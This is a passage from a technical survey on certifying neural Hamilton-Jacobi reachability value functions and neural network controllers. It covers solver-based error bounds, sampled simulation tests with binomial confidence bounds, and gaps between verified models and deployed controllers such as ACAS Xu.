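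Correct values at the horizon cannot replace the condition V ≤ l. If the cart drives away from the drop at 0.6 metres per second, the function x + 0.6τ equals l at the horizon and has D = 0. But it gives the cart's final position instead of its lowest one, so a cart that starts half a metre past the edge gets a value of +0.7 and counts as safe. The terminal condition is enough if the bounded residual is ∂V/∂t + min{0, H}, the form used by Mitchell and colleagues. If this residual stays above −δ, so does ∂V/∂t, and V cannot rise more than δτ above l.

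The bound is often very pessimistic because it applies the worst violation to the whole horizon. In the earlier example of the rover and the post, the untrained V was too high by at most 0.3, and D was −1 only within 0.3 metres of the post's centre. With T = 5, the bound still allows an error of 5. V is capped at 0.2, so no state would count as safe.

The conditions also have to hold wherever the trajectories go. If a solver checks them only inside a box, the bound covers only states whose trajectories stay in the box until T. For a rover that drives at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds, that could exclude every state within 5 metres of the box's border, unless leaving the box counts as failure.

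### Errors in both directions, and kinks

CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, bounds the error on both sides. If the trained V differs from l by at most ε₁ at the horizon, and the residual's absolute value is at most ε₂ everywhere, then

**|trained V − true V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)**

At t = 0, a state whose trained value is above ε₁ + ε₂T is certainly safe, and one whose value is below −(ε₁ + ε₂T) is certainly in the tube. States with values in between could be either.

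The true V usually has kinks, so the proof must not differentiate it. Solanki and colleagues define an upper and a lower comparison function by adding or subtracting a cost of ε₂ per second. They argue that these are viscosity solutions of the equation shifted by ε₂, which avoids the problem because the definition of a viscosity solution differentiates smooth test functions instead of the solution itself. They then state, without giving an argument, that the network lies between the two comparison functions. This step needs the comparison principle, which applies because a network with sine activations is smooth.

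One step of the proof is wrong as printed. For the cart that drives away from the drop, the upper function is x, because the cart is closest to the edge at the start, when no cost has built up. The solution of the shifted equation is instead x + ε₂(T − t). A network that returned this solution would have a residual of only ε₂, yet its output would exceed x, the supposed upper limit.

The final bound is still correct, and the proof can be repaired. Adding ε₂(T − t) to the true V does not change its slopes in x, so the sum solves the shifted equation, even where V has kinks. By the comparison principle, the network's value is then at most this sum plus ε₁, which accounts for the error at the horizon. The lower bound follows in the same way.

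Kinks limit how small ε₂ can get. On the windy track, a smooth function close to V has a residual of about 0.04 at the peak, so for T = 2 the two-sided bound can't fall much below 0.08, however accurate the network is. For a fixed controller, the side of the bound that matters for safety has no such limit, because H is then concave in ∇V and rounding off a kink raises D, which is the cautious direction.

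### From a value to a distance

An error in V moves the edge of the tube by roughly the error divided by the size of V's gradient. An error of 0.01 moves the edge by about 0.01 where the gradient's size is 1, and by about 0.1 where it is 0.1.

Small gradients arise when a controller draws trajectories together. Suppose it steers the cart towards a resting point 0.05 metres past the edge, at a speed equal to the remaining distance. After 2.3 seconds a tenth of that distance remains, so V = 0.1(x + 0.05) − 0.05 and the tube ends at x = 0.45. Raising the level by 0.01 moves the end of the tube to x = 0.55. As the horizon lengthens, the gradient shrinks exponentially while δT grows, so a controller that is stable in this sense can have a very loose certificate.

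For the cart with the two-neuron network, by contrast, the worst-case trajectories spread apart. The gradient at the edge of its tube is about 3.2, so an error of 0.01 moves the edge by only 3 millimetres.

Dividing the error bound by the gradient's magnitude requires a lower bound on that magnitude over the whole strip between the two level sets. If V has a plateau slightly above zero, a small error can change whether a large region is classified as safe.

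### Searching for a violation

Solanki and colleagues train their network much as DeepReach does, but add the largest error in each batch to the loss. Its weight is 10% while the horizon grows and 30% in the final phase. They then alternate between a solver and further training:

1. They write the network, its derivatives and the Hamiltonian as a symbolic formula.
2. The solver looks for a state where the error at the horizon exceeds ε₁, or a state and time where the residual exceeds ε₂. Separate searches for each case and each sign run in parallel.
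3. If a search finds such a counterexample, they retrain the network with 10% of the samples near it and search again.
4. If every search proves that no counterexample exists, the bound holds over the whole domain. They then lower both tolerances by 10% and start again.

To test a given controller, one only needs the safety half of the bound. The solver can look for a time t, a state x, an error e and a disturbance d with

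∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) < −δ

The error and the disturbance are extra unknowns here, so there is no need to compute the minimum in H. The other half is harder because a violation is a state at which the expression exceeds ε₂ for *every* allowed e and d. In both cases the formula includes the controller's neurons.

### What the solver's answer guarantees

CARe uses dReal, a satisfiability-modulo-theories solver, which searches for real numbers that satisfy a given formula. No algorithm can do this exactly for every formula that contains sine. Because sin(πx) = 0 only when x is a whole number, such formulas can encode whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is undecidable. This encoding fails on a bounded domain, where sine has finitely many zeros, but a numerical solver still can't distinguish a residual of exactly ε₂ from one that is larger by less than the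 solver's precision.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid the problem by accepting a small tolerance. Their δ is a solver setting unrelated to the residual bound, so this section writes it as η. A δ-complete solver reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version of it loosened by η has one. For example, loosening turns x = 0 into |x| ≤ η. If both answers are true, the solver may return either.

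Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always do this on a bounded domain. Their algorithm evaluates the formula at each point of a grid fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than η/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Practical solvers instead apply interval arithmetic to whole boxes, discard those that cannot contain a solution, and split the rest. This can still take exponential time, and the problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions.

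A "no solution" answer is more reliable than a counterexample because it holds for the exact formula. A certificate based on it is therefore sound if the software is correct. A counterexample may satisfy only the loosened formula. Evaluating the network at that point would show whether the counterexample is real, and acting on a false one would at worst lead to some unnecessary training.

### The double integrator

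Solanki and colleagues report one case in detail, a point mass whose state is its position and velocity and whose control sets its acceleration. The value function describes the states the mass can reach in 1 second from a disc around the origin. The network had one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons. In the table, ε is the total error bound after 1 second, of which ε₁ makes up 5% and ε₂ 95%.

| ε | Training before the search | Solver time | Result |
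|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training could not bring the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the final bound. The solver ran for about 2 hours and 45 minutes in total. It found counterexamples within minutes, while each proof took between 23 and 92 minutes, because a proof has to rule out a counterexample at every point in the domain.

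A bound of 0.243 is loose for this problem. The disc is the set where x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, with a radius of 0.71. Raising the level by 0.243 would enlarge the radius to 0.86. (A caption in the paper gives the radius as 0.25, and the same shift would then more than double it.)

Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network. The networks in the *ConDR* experiments have three layers of 512 neurons each, far more than the 16 neurons here. The theorem also converts a sampled bound on the residual into a bound on V, but that bound is only as reliable as the sample.

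### Proving a safe set instead of a value

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle plants with up to six state variables by proving less about V. They analyse a fixed controller with perfect state estimates in discrete time, so the plant jumps from x to its next state f(x, π(x)). For every state that the value network labels safe, they prove two properties:

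- *Constraint satisfaction*: the state is not in the failure set.
- *Forward invariance*: the network also labels the next state safe.

It follows by induction that the plant never fails, however long it runs. Errors don't accumulate over the horizon, because only the sign of V matters. But the proof doesn't bound how far the network's values are from the true ones, or how many safe states it leaves out. It also covers only the discrete time steps, so a fast vehicle could pass through a thin obstacle between two of them. And it assumes that the next state always lies inside the box the verifier searched, which must be checked separately.

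Yang and colleagues first train the network on a discounted version of the value equation, which converges more reliably but tends to make the safe set too large. They then use a gradient search to find states, a thousand at a time, that violate one of the two properties, and train the network to correct the violations. An ordinary gradient search stalls near the edge of the safe set because each step would leave the set, so they redirect the search along the edge.

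Correcting violations also shrinks the safe set, sometimes until it is empty. Another loss term counters this by expanding the set to include states that have not failed and whose next state is already in the set.

When the search finds no more violations, a mixed-integer solver, as in the exact methods for bounding commands, looks for any that remain or proves that there are none. For one plant with four state variables, checking a fairly small network could take more than two hours. Yang and colleagues therefore also train the network to activate the same neurons at neighbouring states, which leaves the solver fewer linear pieces to examine.

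They tested the method on nine control tasks, which they published as a benchmark called Cersyve-9. Each value network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They simulated sampled states for 100 steps to estimate what share of the truly safe states the certified set contains.

| Task | State variables | Correcting violations | Final proof | Share of safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
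| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 4 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 3 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 6 s | 40% |

The proof succeeded on all nine tasks. The number of state variables affects the time to remove violations more than the time for the final proof. The arm needed 15 calls to the solver, but its dynamics are linear and the last call took 6 seconds. The cart-pole has fewer variables, but its nonlinear dynamics add many linear pieces.

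These proofs often apply to an approximate model of the plant. The solver accepts only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints with trained ReLU networks. The proofs do not cover the error this introduces. Of the nine tasks, only the double integrator and lane keeping have linear dynamics and constraints, so the proofs for the other seven apply only to approximate models. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a bounded model error as another unknown in the solver's search, but leave this for future work. An estimation error could be added in the same way if the controller is a ReLU network.

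An earlier, unverified value network for the robot dog labelled a starting state safe, but the simulated dog violated its constraint after starting there. The verified network labels every state on that trajectory unsafe.

### Enumerating the violations

A gradient search can miss violations far from its starting points. The mixed-integer solver then has to find them one at a time, which is slow. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a map of the regions where violations occur.

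To draw this map, they sample states, label each by whether it violates one of the two properties, and train a set of randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes. The boxes marked as violating should cover a chosen fraction of all violations, such as 95% by volume, with high confidence. For training, they then draw new states from these boxes and keep only those that an exact check confirms as violations.

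Only the coverage of this map is probabilistic. If the trees miss a region, training may leave violations there, but the mixed-integer solver still has to prove both properties for the finished network. A poor map can therefore waste time without making the certificate unsound.

Clement and colleagues compared the two searches on four Cersyve-9 tasks and on a model racing car that has to pass obstacles. The table gives averages over three runs, and the total time includes all calls to the solver.

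| Task | State variables | Share certified, gradient search | Share certified, enumeration | Total time, gradient search | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Racing car | 4 | no certificate | 61.6% | timed out | 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

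Clement and colleagues claim in their abstract that the certified regions are larger on all benchmarks, but the cart-pole's is slightly smaller. They explain that the cart-pole's violations have curved boundaries, which boxes fit badly. The gains on the pendulum and the unicycle are no larger than the spread between runs, so only the arm shows a clear improvement over an existing certificate. The final proof for the arm took 70 seconds with enumeration instead of 47, perhaps because the certified region is larger. In a separate test, uniform random sampling produced no certificate for the arm within 5,000 training iterations, while enumeration needed about 2,100.

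The time savings are less certain than they look. With gradient search, the standard deviation of the times for the arm is larger than their average. The stated time limit was 150 minutes, but the spread of times for the arm and the unicycle means that some of their runs must have lasted longer, so it is unclear how the limit applied to the racing car. Yang and colleagues had also certified the arm in about 14 minutes after initial training, though with a smaller region. Clement and colleagues tuned both methods for large regions and few solver calls, not for total time.

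They also used the racing car's certificate as a safety filter, with a simple backup controller that takes over when needed. In five simulated runs, the filtered car never collided, but the backup controller driving alone collided in four, even though the certificate covers that controller. These collisions do not contradict the proof, because the verified model keeps the width of the free corridor constant and omits the 0.11-second steering delay and other disturbances added in the simulation.

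### How many state variables a proof can handle

CARe's detailed example has two state variables plus time. Yang and colleagues and Clement and colleagues certify value functions with up to six variables, and these need no time variable because their safe sets hold for an unlimited horizon. Yang and colleagues also mention earlier proofs for special systems with up to eight variables, all of them successive derivatives of a single quantity. Researchers have trained value functions for nine, ten and thirteen variables without certifying them.

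A proof gets harder with more variables because the solver has to cover a larger space. The remaining violations also occupy a smaller share of that space, so the search before the proof finds fewer of them. Training without a proof avoids both difficulties because it doesn't have to rule out violations at points it didn't sample.

For the thirteen-variable quadrotor, *ConDR* therefore gives only a sampled bound. With high confidence, the violation is below 0.158 at 99% of states and times. The theorem that turns δ into a sound tube needs a bound at every state and time, and the violations in the rover and post example would easily fit into the 1% that the sampled bound leaves out.

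## Testing a tube with sampled simulations

Nobody has certified the value functions with nine or thirteen state variables, but an engineer can test them by simulating the plant from thousands of the states they classify as safe. The number of simulations needed does not depend on the number of state variables. However, a small share of the "safe" states may still be unsafe, so the resulting tube is not strictly sound.

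### Counting failures

Lin and Bansal start from a claimed safe set S, usually the states where the trained V exceeds some level. They draw N states independently from S, simulate the plant from each until the horizon, and count the k runs that enter the failure set. They then find an ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a fraction ε of S were unsafe. When that probability is no more than β, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe.

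If no run fails, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ it gives

N ≥ ln(10⁻¹⁶) / ln(0.999), or 36,823 runs

Extra confidence costs little here, since 95% confidence would already take 2,995 runs. A smaller ε costs much more, because halving it doubles N.

The table shows what happens to the bound if some of the 36,823 runs fail.

| Failures | Observed failure rate | ε at 95% confidence | ε at confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |
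|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.008% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.013% | 0.110% |
| 10 | 0.027% | 0.046% | 0.172% |

One failure raises the bound by about a tenth at the higher confidence and by more than half at 95%. At the higher confidence, a test needs about 40,550 runs to still give ε = 0.001 after one failure. The engineer has to choose the number of runs, N, before testing, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

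In Lin and Bansal's tests, the commands come from ∇V and there is no disturbance. The best possible controller does at least as well as this one, so a successful run proves that its starting state lies outside the game's tube. The test is conservative because a failed run counts against S even if a better controller would have succeeded.

### Why one bad state can ruin a correction

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) used an earlier method that allowed no failures. The method found the failing state with the highest trained value and raised the level of V just enough to exclude it. It then drew a new batch from the smaller set and repeated the process until a batch had no failures, usually after three or four rounds. Each batch contained 75,683 states, because the method used a simpler formula that requires about twice as many as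 the inequality above.

The weakness of this method is that the worst error sets the level for the whole state space. Lin and Bansal showed this with a deliberately undertrained value network for a car that had to avoid a circle. The failures clustered around one heading, but the correction enlarged the tube at every heading, including those where V was almost right. They then trained another network to predict the errors, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately, which enlarged the recovered safe set by 35%.

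For a system of three vehicles with nine state variables, the uniform correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. The remaining set was still not entirely safe, and a check on a million fresh states found a failure rate of 5 per million. Simulating more states increases the share removed, because a larger sample usually contains a worse outlier.

The newer test avoids this by counting failures instead of excluding them. For the three vehicles, a set with no observed failures covered 0.56 of the state space, with an assurance of 99.999%. Accepting a lower assurance of 99.974% raised the share to 0.81.

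The larger set permits a share of unsafe states 26 times as high. Nearly all the failures must lie in the added part, since the smaller set had none in its own sample. The added part makes up about a third of the larger set, so its failure rate is roughly three times the average. Testing the two parts separately and giving a figure for each would be more informative.

Lin and Bansal also tried to remove the outliers by training V further on the outcomes of simulated runs. Errors on the cautious side received a thousandth of the weight of the others. At an assurance of 99.99%, the covered share rose as follows:

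| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the first rocket task, much of the gain came from starting states whose runs leave the region covered by training. V had the wrong values there, but its gradient still gave good commands. With no-go zones, the original V was so poor that none of its levels met the target.

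Trying many levels and keeping the best one can raise the probability of a false claim to as much as β times the number of levels tried. Repeating batches has the same effect. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ the increase is negligible, but with β = 0.001 and 30 levels the probability could reach 3%.

### The same guarantee from conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a popular machine learning method, gives the same bound. It assigns a score to each of N calibration examples and ranks the scores. The score of a new example from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places, so it exceeds the (k + 1)-th largest calibration score with probability at most (k + 1)/(N + 1).

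Here each example is a simulated run, and its score is the negative of the lowest value of l along the run. If k of the N runs failed, the (k + 1)-th largest score belongs to the successful run that came closest to failure. A new state is therefore unsafe with probability at most (k + 1)/(N + 1).

This probability is an average over all possible calibration samples, and the actual sample could be unlucky. Requiring confidence 1 − β in the actual sample leads again to the binomial inequality. Lin and Bansal prove the general connection by treating conformal prediction as *scenario optimisation*, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of randomly sampled constraints. Here the solution is a single number, the threshold, and the method discards the k constraints hardest to satisfy.

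*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) links the two methods in both directions and treats the average and sample-specific guarantees separately. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the link to general methods that discard samples, and describes the extension's value as mainly interpretive.

Neither method therefore gives an engineer more assurance than the other, but how the result is reported matters. After 36,823 runs without a failure, the average guarantee is 0.0027%, while the bound at confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ is 0.1%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first may think the test was 37 times stronger.

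### A share of states, not a risk per run

An ε of 0.001 means that at most one in a thousand states of S is unsafe, weighted by the distribution from which the engineer drew them. The chance that a run in service fails can differ, because those runs may start from a different distribution of states. For example, without disturbances, a robot that always leaves from the same dock either fails every time or never does. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) states that its bounds apply to the sampling distribution, not to the states the system meets in operation.

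The bound carries over to another distribution if the engineer can limit how much that distribution differs from the test distribution. If no state is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, the unsafe states together are also at most M times as likely, so the bound rises from ε to Mε.

M can easily be large. Suppose the test covers a field of 200 square metres and all headings, but the rover always starts within one particular square metre and faces within one particular tenth of the circle. Then M is 2,000, and with ε = 0.001 the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A system with nine state variables that uses only half the range of each has an M of 512, which reduces an assurance of 99.974% to about 87%.

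Unsafe states may also cluster where the system operates. Trained value functions tend to be least accurate in narrow gaps between obstacles, and a controller may have to pass through those gaps to reach its goal. In the undertrained car example, the failures clustered around one heading, and a car that patrolled back and forth along that direction would have that heading half the time.

Uniform sampling is especially weak in high dimensions. Smith and colleagues study a drone race with twelve state variables. During flight, their system tests small regions by drawing 158 states from a ball in the state space. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and repeats with new samples until none fail. A batch with no failures gives 99.9% confidence that at most 10% of the ball is unsafe. But in twelve dimensions, an inner ball with half the radius has only 1/4,096 of the volume. Even if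 every state in that inner ball were unsafe, 158 samples would miss all of them 96% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to draw the test states from the distribution expected in service, which makes M equal to 1. If that distribution is uncertain, testing each operating region separately is safer than running one test over all of them. The sampled residual bound in *ConDR* has the same limitation because it also covers only a share of states.

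### Random disturbances are not the worst ones

The tube accounts for every possible disturbance, but a simulated run uses only one. Disturbances drawn at random from moment to moment largely average out, as they did for the earlier cart whose speed kept changing, so a test with one run per state can easily classify an unsafe state as safe. Lin and colleagues' random simulations of the rover missed many unsafe states for this reason.

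Drawing more starting states doesn't help, because every run has the same weakness. The engineer could instead use the disturbance that minimises ∇V · f, but that choice depends on V, the function being tested. Where V is wrongly flat, its gradient can't identify the worst disturbance.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, avoid the search. If something goes wrong, their robot must be able to retreat to a safe disc within 8 seconds without hitting an obstacle. They simulate each retreat without disturbance and assume a known bound r(t) on how far any allowed disturbance could move the robot from the simulated path by time t. A run passes only if the simulated robot stays more than r(t) away from every obstacle and gets more than r(t) inside the edge of the disc. A single run therefore accounts for every allowed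 disturbance, and the binomial inequality applies to the share of runs that do not pass.

For a robot with speed v and turning rate ω, they derive the bound as follows. If a disturbance can change the turning rate by d_θ, the heading is off by at most d_θ t after t seconds. This changes the velocity by at most v d_θ t. A second disturbance pushes the position directly at up to d_p. Adding the two and integrating gives

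r(t) = d_p t + ½ v d_θ t²

With a top speed of 1 metre per second, a d_θ of 0.01 radians per second and a d_p of about 0.028 metres per second, r(8) is 0.55 metres. A robot driving straight can end up almost exactly that far off course, so the bound is correct for this robot and not overly conservative.

A trained network predicts V for each new obstacle map, and the test searches 30 levels of V for the largest set that passes. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray divide β by the number of levels to account for the repeated tests. On 20 random maps, the certified sets covered about 78% of the true sets, and every certified state lay inside the true set as computed on a grid. Prediction and certification together were 2.9 to 8.4 times faster than solving the equation, with the largest gain on the finest grid. If no level passes, which happened in at most 0.3% of cases, the robot uses a smaller set that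 the researchers had tested in advance on 15,000 random combinations of map and state.

They also checked the fallback set on 4,000 new maps, with one run on each. Two runs failed to reach the safe disc in time, and none hit an obstacle. The resulting bound is 0.48%, just under the 0.5% target.

However, this check used random disturbances, redrawn every half second. For a robot driving straight, these typically shift the final position sideways by about 6 centimetres, roughly a ninth of the worst case. The check therefore provides little evidence that the tube holds under the worst disturbances, and that claim depends on the derivation of r(t).

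The paper's theorem also falls short of its stated aim, which is a recovery probability of at least 1 − ε at every state along the robot's path. The theorem only limits the share of bad states in the certified set, so a path that runs close to obstacles could have a larger share of bad states than the set as a whole. In the planning trials, every state the robot visited was in the true set.

### When the controller reacts

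The formula for r(t) also assumes that the disturbed robot carries out the same commands as the simulated one. This holds for a robot that replays a recorded sequence of commands, but not for one whose neural network controller reads a new estimate at every step, because the controller's commands change when the estimate does.

The earlier cart, which a two-neuron network controls using a position estimate that can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, shows how much this matters. In a simulation with perfect estimates, a cart that starts at x = 0.9 moves away from the drop. If the commands could not change, estimation errors would have no effect, so r(t) would be zero and the state would pass. But the true tube for 2 seconds extends to x = 0.913, so estimation errors can cause the real network to let this cart fall.

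To repair the test, r(t) has to include the controller's reaction. This network's output changes by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of change in the estimate. The gap s between the real and the simulated cart therefore grows at a rate of at most s + 0.5, which gives

r(t) = 0.5 (eᵗ − 1)

After 2 seconds the bound is 3.2 metres, so only carts that start beyond about 2.4 metres pass the test. The result is sound but excludes 1.5 metres of safe track. After 8 seconds the bound would be about 1.5 kilometres. A controller that corrects deviations would keep the real gap much smaller, but the engineer would have to prove that.

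Smith and colleagues make a similar simplification for a different purpose, to compare runs from neighbouring starting states. They apply the same commands to both runs and measure the deviation in 158 sampled pairs. Their proof then assumes that the measured bounds all hold together across time steps, although each bound holds only for its own step. The true rate of wrongly certified states could therefore exceed the stated 10%.

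### Testing a given network controller

When the network is given, the simulator runs the network itself, and V is used only to choose S. If S came from a grid or an engineer's sketch on a map instead, the same N and k would give the same ε. The result is therefore that the controller fails from at most a fraction ε of S under the simulated conditions, which doesn't confirm the values of V. A value function that labels almost everything unsafe can pass easily, because S then contains only the easiest states.

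A failure is more informative here than in Lin and Bansal's setting, where it may only mean that the commands derived from V were poor. For a fixed network, a single failed run under allowed errors proves that S contains an unsafe state, and so that the tube is not sound, if the simulation is accurate. Without errors or disturbances, the engineer can also sample states inside the tube, and every run that survives reveals a false alarm. With them, surviving one random sequence does not prove that a state is safe.

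With estimation errors, the engineer can still run two useful tests. In one, the simulator draws the starting state and the whole sequence of errors together, as they would occur in service. Then ε bounds the probability of failure per run, and 36,823 runs without a failure put that probability below 0.1%. However, the error sequences have to be independent. Replaying 200 recorded sequences thousands of times still gives only 200 independent samples of the estimator's behaviour, and 200 runs without a failure support a bound of only 1.5% at 95% confidence.

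In the other test, the engineer keeps the worst-case error bounds and samples only the starting states. For each state, the engineer uses a set-propagation tool to try to prove that the network is safe under every allowed error, and counts any state without a proof as a failure. This plays the same role as r(t) but includes the controller's reactions. At 2 seconds per proof, 36,823 states would take about 20 hours on one machine, and the proofs can run in parallel. The result is still a share of states, but each state that passes is proven safe even under the worst allowed errors.

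## Where the verified model and the deployed controller differ

A proof about a neural network controller applies to a model of the control loop. The model includes assumptions about when the controller acts, what its camera captures, how its processor does arithmetic and how strong the disturbances can be. If any of these assumptions is false, a reachable tube that is correct for the model can leave out states that are unsafe for the real vehicle, and the computation does not detect the error.

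### Commands held between updates

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation used so far lets the command change continuously with the estimate. A digital controller instead reads an estimate, computes a command and holds it until the next update. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with 0.2 seconds between updates travels 1 metre on each command.

Holding each command constant between updates can make a safe controller unsafe. Suppose a cart steers towards a resting point at x = 0.5, half a metre from a drop at x = 0, and its speed in metres per second is 1.5 times the remaining distance in metres. With continuous feedback, the cart slows as it approaches the resting point and never passes it, so the tube is just the failure set. If the controller updates once a second, a cart that starts at x = 2 travels at 2.25 metres per second for the whole second and ends 0.25 metres past the edge. Every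 cart that starts at x = 1.5 or beyond falls. With updates every 0.2 seconds, the cart covers only 30% of the remaining distance on each command and never overshoots. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives the same tube in all three cases because it does not include the update period.

The exact remedy is to add the missing information to the state. What happens next depends on the plant's state x, the command u in force, and the time s since the controller issued it. Between updates, u stays constant and s grows by one second per second. When s reaches the period h, the controller issues a new command, which gives the condition

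V(x, u, h, t) = min over errors e in E of V(x, π(x + e), 0, t)

For the rover, this raises the number of state variables from three to five. At 100 grid points per axis, one copy of V grows from 4 megabytes to 40 gigabytes. If the updates come at known times, t determines s, and four variables are enough. If the controller also chooses among only five commands, the analysis needs just five functions of three variables, one for each command.

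A less exact remedy is to treat the delay as additional estimation error. If every command uses an estimate at most h seconds old, the rover has since moved at most h metres and, at up to 1 radian per second, turned at most h radians. The engineer can widen the error box by those amounts before bounding the network. With h = 0.2, for example, a heading error bound of 0.1 radians would grow to 0.3. The resulting tube is sound even if updates come irregularly, but it is conservative because the solver can use a different outdated estimate at every instant.

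An estimate can be older than one update period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models an aircraft controller that can spend up to one period computing a command, which takes effect only in the next period. Just before the controller replaces that command, the estimate behind it is two periods old. The taxiing aircraft would travel 2 metres in that time.

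### Proofs at different update rates

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) analysed the same kind of taxiing aircraft under continuous feedback and at several fixed rates. They divided its distance from the centreline and its heading into 16,384 cells. In each cell they fitted a linear formula to the network's command and added a margin for the error. CORA then computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

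| Update rate | Distance travelled per command | Cells proved to stay on the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 5 m | 90% |
| 2 per second | 2.5 m | 89% |
| 10 per second | 0.5 m | 76% |
| 100 per second | 5 cm | 0% |
| Continuous | – | 84% |

The fall to 0% is weak evidence about the controller, since faster updates normally improve control. After each step, the method rounds the reached set outwards to whole cells. An aircraft that has moved a few centimetres may count as having reached the next cell, and this can happen at each of the 100 updates per second. The continuous version lets the command change with the state during a longer step and rounds only at the end of that step.

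The 84% figure is not yet proven, because it depends on the margin being wide enough in every cell. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even with up to 12 hours for α,β-CROWN. In a few cells, the tools found that the margin was exceeded by about 5%. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the verified share to 83%, but checking the new margins produced much the same results. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also note that real controllers run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed rate, and they leave variable rates for future work.

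### Why correct single outputs do not prevent collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much can go wrong between commands. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to continue, or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design stores this advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes. The 45 benchmark networks mentioned earlier replace the tables and take up about 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

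Most verification work on these networks checks properties of a single evaluation, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn". A network that alternated between advising left and right turns every second would satisfy this property, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. The property also does not show whether the aircraft turns quickly enough.

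Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, found a similar reversal in a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They bounded its nine networks over 3.65 million cells and proved that no collision occurs if pilots respond immediately and within set acceleration limits. With delays of up to three seconds, the guarantee failed. In their example, the system tells a pilot just below the intruder to descend, but the aircraft is still climbing. Once it is above the intruder, the system reverses its advice, but the pilot starts to carry out the earlier instruction to descend. Forbidding more than one reversal restored the guarantee.

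Clavière and colleagues analysed ACAS Xu itself for two aircraft at the same altitude, flying at 700 and 600 feet per second, with the intruder first detected 8,000 feet away. In about 12 days of computation, they proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The proportion was about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. They did not determine whether the remaining states were safe.

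The analysis covers every moment between updates. The two aircraft can close at 1,300 feet per second, and the collision zone is a circle 1,000 feet across, so a check once a second could miss an aircraft that flies straight through it.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to fixed steps before passing them to the network. This left finitely many possible inputs, so they could run the network on each one that mattered instead of bounding its outputs.

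The method starts from a small set of collision states and an advisory that could have been in force just before. Because the motion is linear while the turn rate is constant, it can compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that set and keeps those whose output matches the assumed advisory. Repeating these steps leads back either to a starting state beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, which means a collision is possible, or to no predecessors.

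In their first attempt, Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts and usually found a collision in under a minute. Rounding could have created such a collision, so they replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding. The aircraft still collided, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

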